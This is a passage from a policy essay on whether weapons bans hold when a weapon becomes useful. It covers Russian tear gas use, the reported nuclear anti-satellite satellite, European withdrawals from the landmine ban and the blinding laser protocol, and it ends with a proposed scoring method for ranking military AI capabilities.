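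Russian troops' reported use of tear gas in Ukraine is a harder case, because Ukraine has a modern army with masks. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), the OPCW confirmed in 2024 that tear gas had been used in Ukraine but did not say who used it. On 17 November 2026 the convention's parties received the results of a Ukrainian investigation into an attack on border guards near Illinka in September 2024. Ukraine has named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. Its investigators believe he ordered a series of attacks in which at least seven tear gas grenades fell on the guards' positions, according to h.ua's *Підозра полковнику РФ через застосування хімічної зброї на Дніпропетровщині* (2026).

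The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine had collected and stored its evidence properly, which makes the evidence more credible but is not an OPCW finding that Russia was responsible. Russia's envoy said that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Officials from 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop (Dunya News, 2026, *Dozens of countries call on Russia*). Russia has also told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces used a choking agent in January and April 2026 (Алешин, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*).

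Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using chemical munitions, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026). If that is even roughly right, Russian troops regularly use tear gas. It can drive soldiers out of their trenches, exposing them to drones and artillery. Gas has therefore kept some military value even against a well-equipped army, at least when that army fights from trenches. Russia denies using it, as Price's theory would predict, and investigators have not confirmed any use of nerve agents on the battlefield.

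## Do cheap bans hold when the weapon becomes useful?

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing when they promised in 1963 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and made the promise binding in 1967. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon. If the accusation is true, Russia has found a use for a weapon that Soviet leaders could easily do without.

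### One bomb against thousands of satellites

In 1963 American intelligence agencies judged orbital bombs by how well they could destroy cities and missile silos, and thought them poor at both. The weapon that the US government now describes would explode in space to disable other satellites. The Starfish Prime test had shown in 1962 that this was possible, but there were few satellites to disable. According to Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, only 24 were in orbit at the time or launched in the following weeks, and at least a third of them were damaged. About 15,800 working satellites now circle the Earth, more than 13,000 of them in low orbit, below about 2,000 kilometres.

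Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, modelled a one-megaton bomb exploding 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic. Its X-rays travel in straight lines, so they would disable only satellites in view of the explosion and within about 2,400 kilometres of it. That is 383 satellites, or 2.9 percent of the low-orbit fleet. The slower effect is much worse. The bomb's radioactive debris gives off electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in a belt around the planet. Satellites cross the belt again and again until their electronics have absorbed too much radiation to work. The model's central case gives these losses for two assumptions about how many kilorads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a satellite can take:

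| Time after the explosion | Disabled, if satellites fail at 40 kilorads | Disabled, if they fail at 120 kilorads |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 98% | 72% |
| 15 days | 99% | 97% |
| 30 days | More than 99% | More than 99% |

Under the lower assumption, a bomb a tenth as powerful would still disable 90 percent of the fleet within about a month. Disabled satellites cannot steer to avoid each other, and in the model the expected number of collisions in the first year is about 19, compared with about one without an explosion.

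If the bomb went off over parts of the Indian Ocean or Indonesia, the electrons would hit the atmosphere before they had drifted all the way round the Earth, and no lasting belt would form. Petersen and colleagues also give every satellite the same tolerance, an average for a fleet they assume to be 90 percent civilian. Military satellites can be much tougher. In their model, half the fleet reaches 40 kilorads in 1.9 days, so at the same rate a satellite built to withstand 300 kilorads would last about two weeks. The bomb would ruin commercial networks within days but take much longer to disable hardened military satellites.

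Armies now depend on those commercial networks. Ukrainian forces communicate through Starlink, which belongs to the American company SpaceX. The United States is also putting hundreds of military satellites into low orbit, and President Trump's planned missile defence system, Golden Dome, would station interceptors in space. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) reviews articles in *Military Thought*, a journal affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. Some of the articles argue that Russia should treat commercial satellites as military targets, and note that operators can quickly restore a network after partial losses. Destroying satellites one at a time is therefore of little use, but a nuclear burst could disable the whole network.

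Stein thinks these worries help to explain Russian interest in a nuclear weapon, but the link is his inference. The countermeasures he reports from the journal (lasers, jamming, precision strikes and clouds of material that would block signals) are not nuclear. The programme also predates Golden Dome and Starlink's part in the war in Ukraine, since Schneider and Süß (2025) report in *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Space?* that American intelligence had been watching it for almost a decade. Both may give Russia a reason to finish the weapon, but neither can be why it started the programme.

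### What is known about the Russian satellite

The accusation became public on 14 February 2024, when the chairman of the House intelligence committee asked President Biden to declassify a report on a serious threat. A White House spokesman said the threat was not a fractional orbital missile (Piotrowski, 2024, *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities*). Officials later confirmed that they meant a nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

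Suspicion has centred on Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up that no other working spacecraft used. Russia said it was testing how electronics stand up to radiation. Mallory Stewart of the State Department replied in May 2024 that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described (Samson, Walton and Brett, 2024, *FAQ*). Some outside experts think the satellite is mainly for observing the Earth. American officials have not claimed that it carries a nuclear weapon, though press reports say it carries a dummy warhead.

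The dispute then moved to the United Nations:

| Date in 2024 | Resolution | Votes for, against and abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Security Council: reaffirm the orbital ban and do not develop such weapons (United States and Japan) | 13–1–1 | Russia vetoed it and China abstained |
| May | Security Council: place no weapons of any kind in space (Russia) | 7–7–1 | The United States, Britain and France vetoed it |
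| December | General Assembly: do not develop such weapons (United States, Japan and Argentina) | 167–4–6 | Passed, with Russia against and China abstaining |

Russia's veto is weaker evidence than it looks. The Council had rejected a Russian amendment that would have extended the April text to all weapons in space, so Russia could present its veto as part of an older dispute over American plans. But the text also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid developing them, so a government that was doing so would have had good reason to block the text.

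On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S had stood fully built near Moscow for several years, and that Russia could launch it within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, traced the stories to early-November intelligence warnings shared among some NATO countries, so the 60 days would run out around the turn of the year. A month earlier the US Defense Intelligence Agency had published a report that repeated the American charge and warned of the sudden loss of thousands of satellites.

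The Russian embassy in Berlin called the German reports unfounded propaganda and said Russia strictly observes the 1967 treaty. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hardly worth taking them seriously". The German government would not confirm the reports but said it took them very seriously (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, promised to keep the alliance safe in space but did not say whether he believed the reports.

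Lewis, who studies nuclear weapons at Stanford University, points out that the German stories do not preserve the original wording of the warnings. In different places they say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. An intelligence analyst would treat these as three different judgements. In *Moscow Storage Wars*, a podcast published on 6 December, Lewis and Stein (2026) were still watching Russia's northern launch site at Plesetsk. They believed the warnings were genuine, though not necessarily correct, and found it odd that Russia would leave a finished weapon in storage for years.

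Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Newsweek that the evidence that anything nuclear was planned was "extremely thin", and that all kinds of people were using the story for political ends (Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). But Schneider and Süß say it appears certain that Russia has a nuclear anti-satellite programme.

The case that Russia has a programme is fairly strong, because two American administrations have accused it of having one and Russia has explained Cosmos 2553's orbit poorly. There is only weak evidence that a launch is imminent, since it rests on one set of warnings that outsiders know only second-hand. Almost all of the evidence on both points comes from the intelligence services of NATO governments, which have not published it.

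A launch might not show whether a state had broken the ban, because nobody can tell from outside what a satellite carries. In 1963 the United States did without inspections because its officials expected to notice any threatening force in a nearly empty sky. That reasoning fails when a single bomb is enough to pose a threat and could sit among thousands of ordinary satellites. The ban has no verification mechanism, and in May 2026 the Secure World Foundation and two other institutes held talks in Geneva on how to verify it. Their report concluded that checks were feasible but difficult, and suggested, among other things, inviting inspectors to examine satellites before launch. The United States, Russia and China have recently agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk, where they could discuss verification.

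### Would Russia need to put the bomb in orbit?

Disabling satellites with a nuclear explosion has become far more useful since 1963, but Russia may still give up little by obeying the treaty. Article IV bans stationing the bomb in orbit, but a missile could carry it up from the ground when it was needed. Schneider and Süß point out that all nine nuclear-armed states have missiles that could do this. The United States chose missiles for its nuclear anti-satellite weapons in the 1960s. Podvig makes the same objection to the reported Russian plan, saying that even for someone who wanted such an explosion, keeping a weapon in orbit "is not the best way to do it".

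The owner of a bomb already in orbit can set it off without a launch that American sensors would detect and might mistake for an attack on the United States. The bomb also serves as a standing threat. Schneider and Süß see Russia's anti-satellite weapons as part of a strategy of blackmail, meant to suggest that Moscow is reckless enough to use them. But an orbiting bomb could fail, and Stein thinks Cosmos 2553 already has. An enemy could also track the bomb and try to disable it before it is used.

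Any such explosion, whether the bomb came from a missile or a satellite, would wreck Russian and Chinese satellites, endanger the crews of the space stations, and break the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in space. It makes sense only in a war desperate enough for Russia to accept those consequences, and in such a war a missile would work nearly as well as a bomb already in orbit. So the ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit mostly denies Russia a way to frighten other countries in peacetime.

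### Orbital missiles return

No treaty in force bans missiles that use part of an orbit, at least as American lawyers read Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. In July 2021 China tested a missile that went partly round the Earth and released a gliding vehicle. The Pentagon later said the missile had flown about 40,000 kilometres, farther than any earlier Chinese weapon of its kind. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

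Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is meant to be able to reach the United States over the South Pole. According to Stein, it had its second successful test on 12 May 2026 after a troubled development. Russia wants such missiles for much the same reason the Soviet Union did in the 1960s, when it hoped to get round American radars. Since the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it has been free to build as many interceptors as it likes, and most of its existing ones guard against attacks from the north.

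Even so, neither country seems to want many fractional orbital missiles. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China might have 60 and Russia 12 by 2035, which would be a small part of either country's force. Both have other ways to get past missile defences, including ordinary missiles with several warheads.

Russia's reported project to hide missiles on the seabed may be another return to an abandoned idea, but it adds little evidence. WDR and NDR were the first to report both the seabed project and the satellite, each time relying on Western intelligence sources, so the two reports do not corroborate each other.

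### Leaving the landmine and cluster munitions bans

The best-documented cases of states changing their minds about a ban are in Europe, where governments did so openly. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. A 2008 convention bans most cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Russia, China and the United States joined neither.

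Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban as well, saying that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. President Alexander Stubb said Finland bordered an aggressive state that was outside the convention and used mines ruthlessly.

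| State and convention | Parliament voted | Notice to the UN | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 18 July 2024 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Latvia, landmines | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania, landmines | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia, landmines | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland, landmines | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
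| Poland, landmines | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These governments gave two reasons for leaving the landmine ban, but only the greater danger of invasion after Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022 explains the change. The other reason was that Russia was not a party to the ban, but it never had been, so its absence was just as good an argument against joining. Mines slow an advancing army whether or not that army has mines too, so the Baltic states would probably still have wanted them in 2025 if Russia had signed the convention and kept to it.

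The military case for anti-personnel mines is reasonable but limited. The convention has always allowed anti-tank mines. Anti-personnel mines protect these by making them dangerous to approach and clear, and dense Russian minefields of both kinds helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. But the convention also allows charges that a soldier sets off by remote control, and armies can cover a minefield with drones and artillery. The International Committee of the Red Cross and other critics of the withdrawals argue that anti-personnel mines keep killing civilians for decades after a war.

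Joining required more of some of the five states than of others. Lithuania had no cluster munitions to give up, and the Baltic states had few mines, so joining required almost nothing of them. Finland and Poland had relied on mines and did not become parties until 2012. Each destroyed about a million of them, Finland after it joined and Poland mostly before. All five left within a few months of each other, so how much they had given up seems to have made little difference to whether they stayed. The threat they faced in 2025 explains their withdrawal much better.

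About 160 states remain in the landmine convention. Most of them, from Austria to the Pacific island states, expect no invasion across a land border and lose nothing by staying. Norway stayed despite its border of about 200 kilometres with Russia. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties everywhere to use mines again. Norway had also hosted the negotiations for the convention in 1997, so leaving would have embarrassed it more than most countries. Its border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, which makes mines less valuable there than in Estonia or Poland.

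Ukraine, the party that needed mines most, could not lawfully leave the Mine Ban Convention during its war with Russia. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead, and several parties objected that the convention does not allow this. The withdrawal rule also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave well before it starts.

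### What the law added

These cases suggest that a treaty does not stop a government for long once the government believes its safety depends on the banned weapon. The law can still change when and how the government acts.

The landmine ban caused delay. The first withdrawals took effect almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The required notice period accounts for only six months of that, and parliaments and public opinion account for some of the rest. The ban's more lasting effect is that Finland and Poland no longer had their old mines and needed to make or buy new ones.

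A state that wants a banned weapon but will not openly leave the treaty has to act in secret. Russia could withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice but has not. It has reportedly answered American missile defences with two weapons. It boasts about Sarmat, which no treaty bans, and denies that Sputnik-S exists. That denial makes Sputnik-S hard to use as a threat, although Western leaks may be conveying the threat anyway. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the law, because Sputnik-S would endanger every country's satellites and Russia would have reason to hide it even if it were legal.

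How much a state's reputation suffers depends on how it leaves. Humanitarian groups protested when Finland and its neighbours left, but these states followed the rules and their allies did not punish them. Russia lost the General Assembly vote by 167 to 4, and even China did not vote with it. Some of the governments that opposed Russia may have cared about the treaty and others only about their satellites, and their votes would look the same either way.

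Allowing states to withdraw lawfully makes a ban easier to leave, but it also means that other states learn who has left and when. Estonia's neighbours knew months ahead that it might acquire mines. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the orbital ban still holds. Because the weapon in question could disable nearly every satellite in low orbit, that uncertainty does more harm than an open withdrawal would.

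Most of the missing evidence is Russian. If Sputnik-S really has stood finished near Moscow for several years, fear of openly breaking the treaty may be part of the reason Russia has not launched it. Chinese displeasure, a technical fault, or a judgement that missiles would be enough may also have kept it on the ground.

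## Is a ban worth having if it changes nobody's plans?

Opponents of arms control have a saying that arms control is possible only when it is not necessary. The bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed fit this saying, since neither superpower seems to have had plans for the weapons it gave up. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, these opponents sometimes cite the strategist Fred Iklé, who asked what governments would do after they caught another country cheating. Iklé worried that the injured side would only restore the old balance of forces, so a country that cheated might win and could not lose. He thought that to deter cheating, a country must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. But he did not conclude that arms control was pointless, and he later ran the US arms control agency.

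The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that states arm because of their political aims, so hostile states will not give up weapons that serve those aims. They reach agreements after the hostility has eased. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) renews the argument and adds that the United States keeps even to the "spirit" of treaties that its adversaries ignore. In the foreword, Keith Payne complains that Washington oversells agreements and then tolerates violations to protect the arms control process.

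Gray's argument fits both the INF Treaty, which the superpowers signed as their relations improved, and the recent withdrawals from the landmine ban. It fits the orbital ban less well, because the superpowers endorsed that ban a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Hostile states can evidently agree to give up a weapon neither wants.

The saying covers only weapons that nobody wants and weapons that somebody wants badly. It leaves out assurance problems, where each state would hold back if its rival did, and where a ban can be both necessary and possible.

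Critics also complain that governments get credit for easy bans while keeping the weapons they value. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains why people who favour arms control disagree about this. Those who want to remove the most destabilising weapons tend to see a partial measure as a missed chance to solve the whole problem, while those who want general disarmament tend to accept it as a step towards that goal.

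Banning weapons that states do not want may also weaken verification. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1962 that each ban without inspections would become a precedent for later ones. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, but the precedent probably mattered little, because the Soviet Union opposed inspections anyway.

### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. This is a good test of the sceptics' case because several countries had worked on such weapons and one army was about to buy some. The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense, so even a low-energy laser can blind.

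Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. When it tried again with Switzerland in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led the campaign for a ban. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one, and only the United States opposed any agreement at all.

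The main account of the American programmes comes from Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). This campaign group had identified ten that May and later found six more. It cites estimates that the United States had spent over $400 million without fully fielding a single weapon. These are some of the weapons that governments and companies had developed:

| Weapon | Before the ban | What happened to it |
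|---|---|---|
| Laser Dazzle Sight (Britain) | On warships in the early 1980s | Britain discontinued it |
| C-CLAW (United States) | In development for close combat | The Army cancelled it in December 1983 |
| Dazer (United States) | Two existed | Special forces shelved it after September 1995 |
| Laser Countermeasure System, LCMS (United States) | The Army planned to buy about 2,500 for $275 million | Civilian leaders cancelled it in October 1995 |
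| ZM-87 (China) | On sale at an arms fair in spring 1995 | The maker, Norinco, apparently withdrew it |

The LCMS was the most serious of these. It fitted onto a rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). The Army signed a first contract on 31 August 1995. The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and announced support for a treaty. The Army tried to continue, arguing that the LCMS was for disabling gun sights and other optics. On 5 October Perry's deputy ordered it to stop. The Army's vice chief of staff, General Ronald Griffith, obeyed but insisted that the weapon was lawful and consistent with Pentagon policy, according to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995).

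The agreement, a protocol to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

The negotiators protected the lasers that armies already valued. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. The protocol therefore exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars, and she argues that this cannot be called a side effect.

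### Poor weapon or effective ban?

According to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, the Pentagon's spokesman said that the LCMS had little real value and that its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else. He was defending a decision already made, and Human Rights Watch, which also doubted the weapon's usefulness, was campaigning for the ban.

Better evidence comes from people who wanted the lasers. Brigadier General Jack Nix of the Army's infantry school thought they would be ideal for peacekeeping and similar missions, but admitted that hundreds of millions of dollars had produced nothing in service. In July 1995 the Army acknowledged that it had not worked out tactics for them. A gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit, and guided weapons could already destroy the same targets. The Army had dropped its C-CLAW laser twelve years before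 the ban because it gave other research higher priority, according to NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled*.

The armed services did not all agree, however. The Marine Corps had a formal requirement for a laser of this kind and ranked it fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat.

Perry could cancel the LCMS with little military loss because it wasn't very useful, but that doesn't explain why he did so that autumn, five weeks after the Army had signed a contract. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, further pressure from the ICRC and letters from members of Congress with prompting the Pentagon's review. As a campaigner she had reason to, but the timing supports her account, since Perry announced the new policy three weeks before the conference opened. Without the campaign, the Army would probably have bought at least its first batch. The ban therefore changed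 the Army's plans a little but hardly affected those of the American government as a whole.

Some of the work continued under the name "dazzlers", lasers that are supposed to blind only temporarily. Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that developers seemed to be modifying earlier weapons, including the LCMS, into dazzlers. A dazzler can cause permanent injury at close range, so whether its effects are temporary depends partly on how a soldier uses it. A press report reproduced with Garamone's *U.S. Protests Chinese Interference With U.S. Planes in Djibouti* said that four Chinese laser guns appeared in a state newspaper in 2015, and that two had "blinding laser weapon" in their names. Making these guns would not breach the protocol, which does not cover production.

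No state is known to have used a permanently blinding laser in war since the ban. This is weak evidence that the ban works, because armies had barely used such lasers before it either. American military doctors did, however, think it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war.

The complaint about undeserved credit has some force here. Governments had called the Vienna conference mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which were maiming civilians in many countries. The landmine talks broke down, and the delegates agreed instead to ban a laser weapon that hardly anyone had. But the laser talks had taken only four half-days, and many of the same governments banned anti-personnel mines two years later, so the easy ban does not seem to have delayed the harder one.

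The ban also does not cover more valuable lasers. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the law forbids a laser that blinds a soldier but allows one that burns him to death. Keller (2026) reports in *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years* that, after waves of Iranian drone attacks, the Pentagon wants high-energy lasers in service within three years. The protocol does not restrict these lasers unless they are also designed to blind.

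### What a ban can do when nobody is building

Defenders of such bans say a ban can settle an assurance problem before fear starts a race. In the earlier example of states A and B, each holds back as long as it puts the chance of its rival building below one third. Suppose an alarming report raises A's estimate to one half. A then expects −3 from going without the weapon and −2.5 from building it, so it builds. If a ban lowers the estimate to one fifth, A expects −1.2 from going without and −1.6 from building, so it holds back, and the ban has prevented a race that neither side wanted.

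Easing a state's fear of a rival's weapon changes its plans only if it would otherwise respond by building one of its own. A state that does not want the weapon at all would not build it in any case.

Fear of other countries' lasers did affect the laser programmes. The Marines wanted a laser partly because they expected enemies to use lasers against them. In the 1980s American officials had condemned the lasers they thought the Soviet Union might build. A blinding laser gives little protection against another one, so there was not much military reason to match a rival's, but armed services sometimes ask for a weapon because the other side has it. The protocol could ease such fears only slightly, because it provided no way to check who was making the lasers.

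A ban may also discourage third states from acquiring a weapon, even if the states that negotiate the ban are not rivals. This requires only that someone else might want the weapon and that those able to make it stop selling it. Perry's deputy, John White, cancelled the LCMS partly because he saw a chance to stop the weapon from spreading. Pentagon officials thought that Norinco was aiming the ZM-87 at "rogue states". Doswald-Beck reported only "indications" that Norinco had withdrawn it. If the company did, that is the best evidence that the ban affected anyone outside the United States.

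The campaigners may have exaggerated how fast the lasers would spread. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, the ICRC told the conference that a laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, but the Army expected to pay $85,000 to $100,000 for each LCMS. Experts at an ICRC meeting in 1991 argued more carefully that rich countries would keep a monopoly for 20 to 30 years at most and would then face the weapon themselves. Human Rights Watch says this helped persuade armed forces that they were better off if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did. The argument depends on fear of future enemies rather than present ones.

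A ban also gives other states a rule to invoke if a state later decides it wants the weapon. Roberts thinks that arms control treaties were essential in building support for the harsh terms imposed on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's recent invasion of a neighbour must also have built support. But he adds that states seldom act on violations that do not threaten them. In his account, East Asian governments cared little about Iraq's weapons, and Middle Eastern governments cared little about North Korea's.

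The laser ban has provided little insurance. In 2018 the United States formally complained to China that someone had aimed lasers at American aircraft near the two countries' bases in Djibouti, slightly injuring two pilots' eyes. China rejected the charge, according to Shephard Media's *China rejects US military claims of laser attacks on pilots*. Both countries had accepted the protocol, but according to The War Zone, both maintain that it allows dazzlers. That exception made the ban easy for states to accept, but it also made the ban hard to invoke over incidents like this one.

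### The right time for a ban

Supporters of early bans argue that a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it. The history of aerial bombing supports this but also shows how short the opportunity can be. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons were too inaccurate to be much use, and the delegates set a time limit because they expected better balloons soon. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy opposed it because they were making progress with aircraft. Britain, which had refused to accept the first ban, now wanted to extend it because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. Italy bombed Ottoman forces in Libya from an aeroplane in 1911, and by 1918 all the main powers had bombed enemy cities.

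The laser ban came later in the weapon's development than Sweden had hoped. Sweden's proposals failed for two decades while the weapon seemed imaginary. Doswald-Beck thinks that Norinco's sales leaflet and the planned production of the LCMS ended governments' indifference. By then the weapon was real enough to worry ministers, but no army had yet trained with it or planned around it.

An easy ban can also become the model for a harder one. The best example is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which 19 states gave up bullets that explode in the body. Russia had developed such bullets and offered to renounce them if others did. Britain made sure the promise applied only in wars between signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s Britain began making bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded in the body without exploding. Other governments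 used the declaration to argue that the new bullets were just as bad, and banned them in 1899. Some probably also wanted to deprive Britain of an advantage. Britain held out until 1907, when it gave way largely to protect its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets.

Supporters of early bans make a similar claim about bombing, arguing that the rules of 1899 and 1907 eventually led to a 1977 treaty that protects civilians from air attack. But two world wars came in between, and governments might have written the same treaty without the earlier ban on bombing from balloons. Over such a long period, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim.

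In 2015 Human Rights Watch proposed the laser ban as the model for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the laser ban had worked because states knew exactly what they were giving up, the ban was narrow, and dazzlers could often do the same job. She thought autonomous weapons were uniquely effective in some situations, already in use and hard to define. Of the twelve features she associated with successful bans, only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had conceded that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", but argued that the greater importance of autonomous weapons made a ban more urgent. Crootof objected that this importance gives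 states a reason to ban the weapons but does not make states more willing to do so. She recommended that states instead negotiate rules on how to use the weapons, as they had done with nuclear arms.

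## How can AI capabilities be ranked by what states would lose without them?

AI has so many uses that a government can hardly decide whether it wants the technology as a whole, the way it can with blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare a ban on all military AI to a promise by nineteenth-century states to fight without any product of the industrial revolution. Those states did restrict particular products, such as exploding bullets. Governments could likewise restrict particular uses of AI, and they would miss some uses far more than others.

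### Three ways to judge a ban

Scharre and Lamberth, who worked on AI at a Washington think tank, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They concluded that a limit succeeds when states want it and can make it work. In deciding whether they want it, states weigh the weapon's military value against its horribleness, meaning the injuries it causes, the civilians it kills and the instability it creates. Whether the limit works depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in battle, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states must agree. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states have kept them because they are far more useful.

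Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, listed eight features that make a ban more likely to succeed:

- the weapon causes needless suffering
- it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians
- it is ineffective
- another weapon can do the same job
- the ban is clear and narrow
- earlier rules cover the weapon or a similar one
- the public campaigns against it
- enough states commit themselves, including those that own the weapon

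She found that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon of the time could. She thought chemical weapons and landmines might be exceptions, because states gave them up even though they were useful. Landmines are a weaker exception now that five European states have left the ban. The clarity of a ban, earlier rules, campaigns and commitment help predict whether the ban will succeed, but they are little help in judging what a state would lose by it.

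Another obstacle is that almost every military technology also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell the military use from the civilian one, and by how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, states need inspectors, but if the technology is also widespread, those inspectors will learn secrets unrelated to the ban.

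| | The technology has few uses | The technology has many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Best prospects (long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites) | Agreements with limited inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Agreements with intrusive inspection (nuclear material) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970) |

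Satellites went from the best position for arms control to the worst, because by the late 1970s both militaries and companies were using spacecraft for many purposes. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet Union therefore kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. Those talks failed, and so did two later rounds in the 1980s.

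Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian AI systems will look alike and states will not let rivals examine software that runs through their armies and companies. This is a good reason to doubt that any treaty could limit military AI in general. But they deliberately left out of their theory how much states want a technology. The only agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the United States gave up little. Their warning therefore matters most for capabilities that states would miss if they gave them up.

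### A procedure for scoring

The three approaches can be combined into a procedure that anyone can repeat:

1. Describe one use of AI narrowly, and name the state that would give it up and the date.
2. Ask what the state would use instead.
3. Score the use from 0 to 4 on each of the five criteria below, and write down the reason.
4. Add the scores. A higher total means a greater loss.
5. Change the weights and see which ranks move.

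| Criterion | 0 means | 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Other means do the job as well | Nothing else does a vital job |
| Economic value | The use earns nothing | Much of the economy would suffer |
| Control | The user cannot predict or stop the effects | The effects stay where the user wants them |
| Rival's advantage | Having it too would be no help against a rival that has it | Only having it too would protect the state |
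| Entanglement | A ban would affect nothing else | A ban would remove or expose many permitted uses |

Military value and rival's advantage correspond to *a* and *m* in the example of states A and B. Rival's advantage covers only the harm that a state could avert by having the capability itself. A rival's germ weapons, however terrifying, score low if owning germ weapons would not help the state avert the harm. Military value includes other kinds of security, such as policing, and assumes that the capability works as intended. The control score covers the risk that it does not, so the same weakness is not counted twice.

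The list does not include how horrible a capability is, except where the horror results from a lack of control. Horror helps explain why governments might want a ban, but it does not measure what they would lose. The list also omits how easily a ban could be verified and how many states would need to join, because these affect whether a ban would work rather than what states would lose.

### Trying it on past bans

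Weapons that states have already renounced provide a rough test.

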